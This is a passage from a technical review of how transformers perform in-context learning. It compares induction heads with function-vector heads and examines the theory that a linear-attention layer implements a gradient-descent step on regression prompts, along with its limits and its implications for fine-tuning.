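In-context learning more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the model sees several examples of a task in the prompt and completes a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is Cairo, which literal copying from the prompt cannot produce. Other attention heads, called function-vector heads, seem better suited to such tasks. Their output carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital". To identify them, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts and insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head has supplied information about the task.

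*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the others. Still, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so an experiment that removes induction heads can also remove function-vector heads.

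Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test, each time leaving the strongest heads of the other type in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap widened as models grew. In the smallest model, the two types were about equally important. Small and large models had the same two types of head, but a conclusion about their relative importance drawn from small models would have been wrong for the larger ones.

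The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes from using the same name for two different abilities.

In other ablations, induction heads appear to matter more. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova in which removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to 32% on abstract pattern tasks. In Sabry and Belz's own models, which have up to a billion parameters, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads. Comparisons with random heads don't show how much of the damage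 comes from removing heads that also carry function vectors.

Sabry and Belz also tried to strengthen the induction circuit during training by mixing short repeated sequences of random tokens into the text. Induction activity increased, but few-shot performance did not improve consistently. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple function tasks, such as capitalizing a word. Its performance also fell the most when they removed its induction heads. High induction scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on its induction heads.

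### Heads that change role

Some heads change function during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads from around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads from around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may do several things at once, in which case their induction scores would fall only because their attention has become more varied.

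If induction were a necessary step, preventing it should also prevent few-shot learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model without the loss on tokens that complete an earlier pair, which were 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. A model trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were left out, not how many.

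They then tested the models on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as translating a word. The correct answer sometimes appears among the examples by chance, so they ran a second test without such examples.

| Training | All examples allowed | Correct answer excluded from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| No loss on copyable tokens | 19.5% | 22.1% |

The model with little copying did as well as the normal one overall, and better when copying could not help. Its few-shot ability appeared at about the same point in training, without the usual bump in the loss, and it still developed function-vector heads. So this kind of few-shot learning does not require a sudden, strong rise in induction, though it might require weak induction, because the model still had some induction heads. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses only one run of each model.

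Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, using only texts where copying could predict neither token. On these texts, the normally trained model no longer improved suddenly, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the model trained without copyable tokens.

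## Linear regression in context

Theories of few-shot learning are hard to check exactly because nobody can write down the best possible answer to a prompt of, say, translation examples, but in linear regression there is a formula for it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) turned regression into an in-context task, and later papers solved a one-layer version. The solution is a step of gradient descent, which is a different mechanism from the copying in an induction head.

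Each prompt has its own hidden vector w, with d random entries. The prompt lists random inputs x₁ to xₙ, each followed by its label yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and ends with a query x. The network has to output w·x. Because w changes with every prompt, the network cannot store it in its weights and has to infer it from the examples. Without noise, d or more examples determine w, and least squares recovers it exactly.

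Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on this task with d = 20. Its error, as a fraction of the average squared answer, was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40. The model could not have achieved this by recalling a similar w from training, because even the best match among the 32 million it was trained on would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

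Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each example is one token that holds both xᵢ and yᵢ, and the last token holds the query and a zero. Suppose a head uses the inputs as its queries and keys and the labels as its values. With a scaling factor η/n, its output at the last token is

ŷ = (η/n) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

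Suppose we fit a linear model v·x to the same examples by gradient descent, starting from v = 0. The loss is (1/2n) Σ (v·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and its gradient at zero is −(1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step with learning rate η gives v = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction v·x equals the head's output. This "learning" takes place in the network's activations while its weights stay fixed.

To test whether training leads to such weights, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, including on inputs of a different scale. After they allowed for rescalings that cancel out, weights partway between the trained and constructed ones gave the same loss.

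Two papers then proved that the match was no accident. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, showed that for normally distributed inputs of equal variance, any weights that minimize the loss carry out one such step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, also covered inputs with unequal variances. The best layer then uses a separate step size for each direction. For a direction with variance λ it is

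1 / (λ + (λ + Σλₖ)/n),

where the sum runs over the variances of all directions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training by gradient descent in continuous time reaches the optimum from a suitable starting point. For this layer, then, researchers have a construction, the global optimum and a guarantee about training, which is more than they have for most toy models.

Another result of Mahankali and colleagues suggests that the layer's limits, rather than the task, determine the algorithm. When a nonlinear function, such as a random neural network, generates the labels, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model. The layer can combine the examples only through sums of products, so it cannot invert a matrix, as least squares requires.

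### How much error one step leaves

Let S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Since yᵢ = xᵢ·w, one step produces the estimate ηSw. For random inputs of unit variance, S averages to the identity matrix and S² averages to (n + d + 1)/n times the identity. The expected squared error, as a fraction of the signal, is therefore

1 − 2η + η²(n + d + 1)/n.

The best step size is η = n/(n + d + 1), which agrees with the formula of Ahn and colleagues, and the remaining error is

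(d + 1)/(n + d + 1).

For d = 5 and n = 20, the best step size is 0.77 and the error is 0.23, although least squares would make no error at all. The comparison with the transformer that Garg and colleagues trained is worse still:

| Examples (d = 20) | One gradient step | Trained transformer | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.34 | 0.0006 | 0 |

One step of gradient descent would need about 35,000 examples to reduce the error to 0.0006. Garg and colleagues had included almost the same rule, with a step size of 1, among the weak baselines that their transformer easily beat. The solved model is much less capable than the networks it was meant to explain.

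More layers allow more steps. When d is large, L steps with the best fixed step sizes leave an error of

1 / (1 + r + r² + … + r^L),

where r = n/d. For twelve steps this is about 0.0001 at r = 2, better than the transformer's error with 40 examples. At r = 1 it is 1/13, or 0.077, nearly four times the transformer's error with 20 examples. The formula is only approximate for d = 20, but the gap is large enough to make plain gradient descent with one step per layer an unlikely account of this network.

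Von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper linear-attention networks learn a method that improves on plain gradient descent. Each layer also transforms the inputs to even out their variances, which speeds up later steps. Ahn and colleagues showed that this method corresponds to a stationary point of the loss, though not necessarily the global optimum. Researchers have not settled which algorithm transformers with softmax and MLP layers learn. In earlier work by Akyürek and colleagues, small models behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like least squares.

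### A limit with finite training data

The optimality proofs assume an unlimited supply of training prompts. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, worked out what happens with a fixed set of N prompts that share T different task vectors w. They let all the quantities go to infinity while keeping three ratios constant:

- n/d, because estimating d unknown numbers takes a number of examples proportional to d.
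- T/d, because a similar number of tasks is needed to learn how tasks vary.
- N/d², because the layer has about d² adjustable weights.

In this limit the test error is an explicit function of the three ratios, the label noise and the strength of regularization. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with d = 100 agree with it. The simplest case has long prompts, unlimited tasks and almost no regularization. Writing τ for N/d² and ρ for the variance of the noise, the error is

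1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) for τ < 1, and ρτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1.

| N/d² (ρ = 0.01) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises sharply near N = d² and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. At the peak, the layer has just enough weights to fit every training label, including the noise, but only if those weights take extreme values. Stronger regularization flattens the peak.

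Lu and colleagues found the same peak in small transformers with softmax and MLP layers. They fitted its position as a power of d and got exponents between 1.66 and 2.13 across architectures, where the theory predicts 2. This is good evidence for the scaling within this task. As they point out, the peak probably has no counterpart in language-model pretraining, because most of that text is new to the model.

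### From known tasks to new ones

A network trained on only a few task vectors could learn those tasks instead of regression. Lu and colleagues measured this by subtracting the error on training tasks from the error on new tasks. For T training task vectors of dimension d, with long prompts, many training prompts and little noise, the difference is close to 1 − T/d when T is below d and zero when T is above d.

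The formula reflects how much of the space the task vectors span. When their number, T, is less than d, they span only part of it, and a layer that learns to handle only that part misses a fraction 1 − T/d of a new task. Lu and colleagues call this regime memorization, but the layer has memorized a subspace and cannot pick one task from a list.

A full transformer apparently can do that. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained an eight-layer transformer on noisy regression with d = 8. They compared its outputs with two formulas. If w is always one of T known vectors, the best estimate is a weighted average of those vectors, in which vector j has a weight proportional to

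exp(−Σ (yᵢ − wⱼ·xᵢ)²/2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance. If w can be any normally distributed vector, the best estimate is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average, doing well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its performance changed smoothly towards that of ridge regression. The effect of extra training, however, reversed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. More prompts per task brought the transformer closer to the weighted average below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it, although the set of tasks was still finite.

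This makes it harder to predict a network from the formula for its optimum. The weighted average exactly minimizes the training loss for every finite T, so above the threshold the transformer was moving towards a solution with a higher loss. Undertraining does not seem to explain this, because training a smaller transformer four times as long did not move the threshold. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training is inherently biased towards simpler solutions. Adding weight decay lowered the threshold, which is consistent with that explanation, but it also made performance worse.

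The two studies agree that the threshold number of tasks grows in proportion to the dimension d, but they disagree widely on its size. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the threshold roughly doubled each time d doubled, from about 2¹⁴ at d = 8 to 2¹⁶ at d = 32. That is about 2,000 tasks per dimension, whereas in the solved model the transition comes at one. In Lu and colleagues' own small transformers, the difference between new and old tasks disappeared at less than one task per dimension.

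Part of the discrepancy comes from the definitions, since one study located the point where the two errors meet and the other located the point where the effect of extra training reverses. Capacity probably matters too, because a network that can store more tasks depends less on a general rule. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of only about 2¹¹ to 2¹² tasks in a smaller transformer. The linear theory can't capture this effect because its model gains weights only when d increases.

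### Labels outside the training range

Multiplying every label in a prompt by ten multiplies the predictions of both one gradient step and least squares by ten. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) found in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* that ordinary transformers fail this kind of test. They trained more than 30 small models with softmax attention on functions y = ax + b, mostly with a, b and x from a standard normal distribution. They then increased the standard deviation of a and b. The table gives the squared errors.

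| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Average label of the three nearest inputs | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always answering zero | 2.19 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199 |

If the transformer's predictions scaled with the labels, multiplying a and b by ten would multiply its squared error by 100. The initial error rounded to 0.0, so it would have risen to less than 5, but the observed error was 73.5. The models' outputs levelled off at "boundary values", often close to the largest and smallest values in training. Training on a wider range moved the boundaries outwards but made the models less precise.

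Naim and colleagues conclude that the models do not use linear regression at all, but the data support only the narrower conclusion that the models do not carry it out exactly for all inputs. A network could approximate least squares within its training range and saturate outside it, since softmax attention and layer normalization both limit how far activations can grow. The error of Garg and colleagues' transformer hardly rose when they doubled the query or made it 16 times smaller, and the transformer's output changed with the query in almost exactly the direction of w. Good performance near the training range is therefore weak evidence of an exact algorithm.

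### Examples that resemble each other

Neighbouring parts of a text are related, whereas all the regression prompts so far contain independent inputs. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, added correlations to the solvable model. If the examples are correlated with each other but not with the query, the layer performs as if it had a shorter prompt of independent examples, with length

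n_eff = n(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ).

Here k₂ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, averaged over all the examples. It equals 1 when the examples are independent.

Without noise, the formula follows from the earlier calculation, because correlations change the average of S² to 1 + k₂(d + 1)/n times the identity. If the correlation between two examples falls as e^(−distance/5), neighbours have a correlation of 0.82, k₂ is about 5, and 100 examples are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. For d = 5, the error of the best single step then rises from 0.06 to 0.23.

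The one-step solution therefore still applies after this change, with a different effective n. It works less well when the query is also correlated with the examples, as the next word in a text usually is with the words before it. That correlation contains information about the answer, and Letey and colleagues found that linear attention gained only modestly from it, while softmax attention gained much more. They suggest that softmax can concentrate on the most informative examples, while linear attention has to compress all of them into the same few sums. Their formulas can fail when correlations extend over much of the prompt.

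### From "can" to "does"

The construction proves that a transformer can perform gradient descent on its prompt, and the optimality theorems show that a linear-attention layer does so after training on regression. Neither result establishes what a language model does after training on text. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that language models also perform gradient descent on their prompts, and expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

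Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the earlier experiments could not have settled this question. The networks in those experiments were trained only on prompts of inputs and labels and tested on the same kind of task, whereas language models acquire in-context learning from text that mostly lacks this format. The objection is sound, and proving theorems about regression prompts cannot resolve it.

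Shen and colleagues also object to the constructed weights:

- The scaling factor η/n depends on the number of examples, which a model does not know in advance, and it becomes infinite when there are none.
- More than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, far more than in LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters.
- In GPT-J, the weights kept changing during a stretch of training in which few-shot ability hardly changed, so no single set of weights can be responsible.

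Von Oswald and colleagues' paper partly answers the last two objections. Their construction fixes only certain products of matrices, so many different weights perform the same step. Rotating the residual stream would also fill in the zeros without changing any output, so counting zeros is a poor test. The scaling factor is a more serious problem for linear attention, although softmax attention partly avoids it by averaging over the examples instead of summing them.

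More direct evidence comes from experiments on LLaMA-7B. Shen and colleagues gave the model up to eight examples of a classification task, such as sorting news articles by topic, either in the prompt or as data for fine-tuning by gradient descent. The order of the examples does not matter when the gradient is averaged over all of them, but it strongly affected the model's in-context predictions. In-context learning was also considerably more sensitive to order than two methods that process examples one at a time, which do depend on order. This sensitivity rules out an exact match with the constructed layer, which ignores order, but the model could still be taking an approximate gradient step that gives some positions more weight.

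In-context learning and fine-tuning also changed the output distribution differently. Shen and colleagues compared the ten most probable tokens after each, and the lists overlapped less between the two procedures than between two in-context runs with the examples in a different order. On the news task, the fine-tuned model got 42% right with eight examples and needed hundreds to reach accuracy comparable to in-context learning.

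This comparison is less conclusive than the one about order. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the model that differed only in learning rate and training time, most pairs also had little overlap, so low overlap cannot show that in-context learning differs from gradient descent. The comparison also fine-tuned the whole model, whereas von Oswald and colleagues proposed a gradient descent step on a small linear model represented inside the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, and again found a gap. They acknowledge that they could not search all the places where such an inner model might be, and that the universal claim they tested may be stronger than anyone needs.

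The hypothesis therefore remains unproven for language models, and its exact form is very probably false. A better test would be to locate the supposed inner model, change its state as one more gradient step would, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### A prediction about fine-tuning

The solved layer can still be useful if its predictions depend on something it shares with language models. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) uses the layer to study a practical problem with fine-tuning. Developers often fine-tune a model to do one task without examples, and afterwards the model may learn less from examples in a prompt.

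They derived the best weights for a linear-attention layer after several kinds of fine-tuning on a target task w₀. The table gives the error beyond unavoidable noise for d = 5, where 1 is the error of always answering zero. The layer was first trained on long prompts. "Many examples" means the limit of infinitely many.

| Fine-tuning | Target task, no examples | Target task, many examples | Opposite task (−w₀), many examples |
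|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value matrix, also training with examples | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning all the weights makes in-context examples harmful even on the target task. The value matrix now stores w₀, so the layer can compute the answer from the query alone. But the query and key matrices no longer compare inputs, and the head gives every token equal weight. Adding examples therefore averages the right answer with irrelevant numbers, which shrinks the prediction towards zero. Freezing the query and key matrices preserves the comparison between inputs, which the layer needs to learn from examples.

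Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Updating all the attention weights raised accuracy when the prompt contained no examples but lowered it when the prompt contained seven. Updating only the value matrices gave a similar improvement without the loss. Adding a training objective that included examples in the prompt raised few-shot accuracy on humanities questions and lowered it on science and engineering questions. All three changes go in the direction the theory predicts, although the theory makes no numerical predictions for a model like this.

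The agreement is not evidence that Qwen performs gradient descent, because the prediction requires only that queries and keys select information and values supply it. That is a much weaker assumption than a particular learning algorithm, and it does not depend on linear labels or independent inputs. An induction head, for example, also uses its query and key matrices to find relevant earlier tokens, and would be impaired in the same way if fine-tuning changed them. Updating only the value matrices also alters fewer weights, which might by itself preserve older abilities. The model had probably undergone instruction tuning as well, so Lee and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary evidence.
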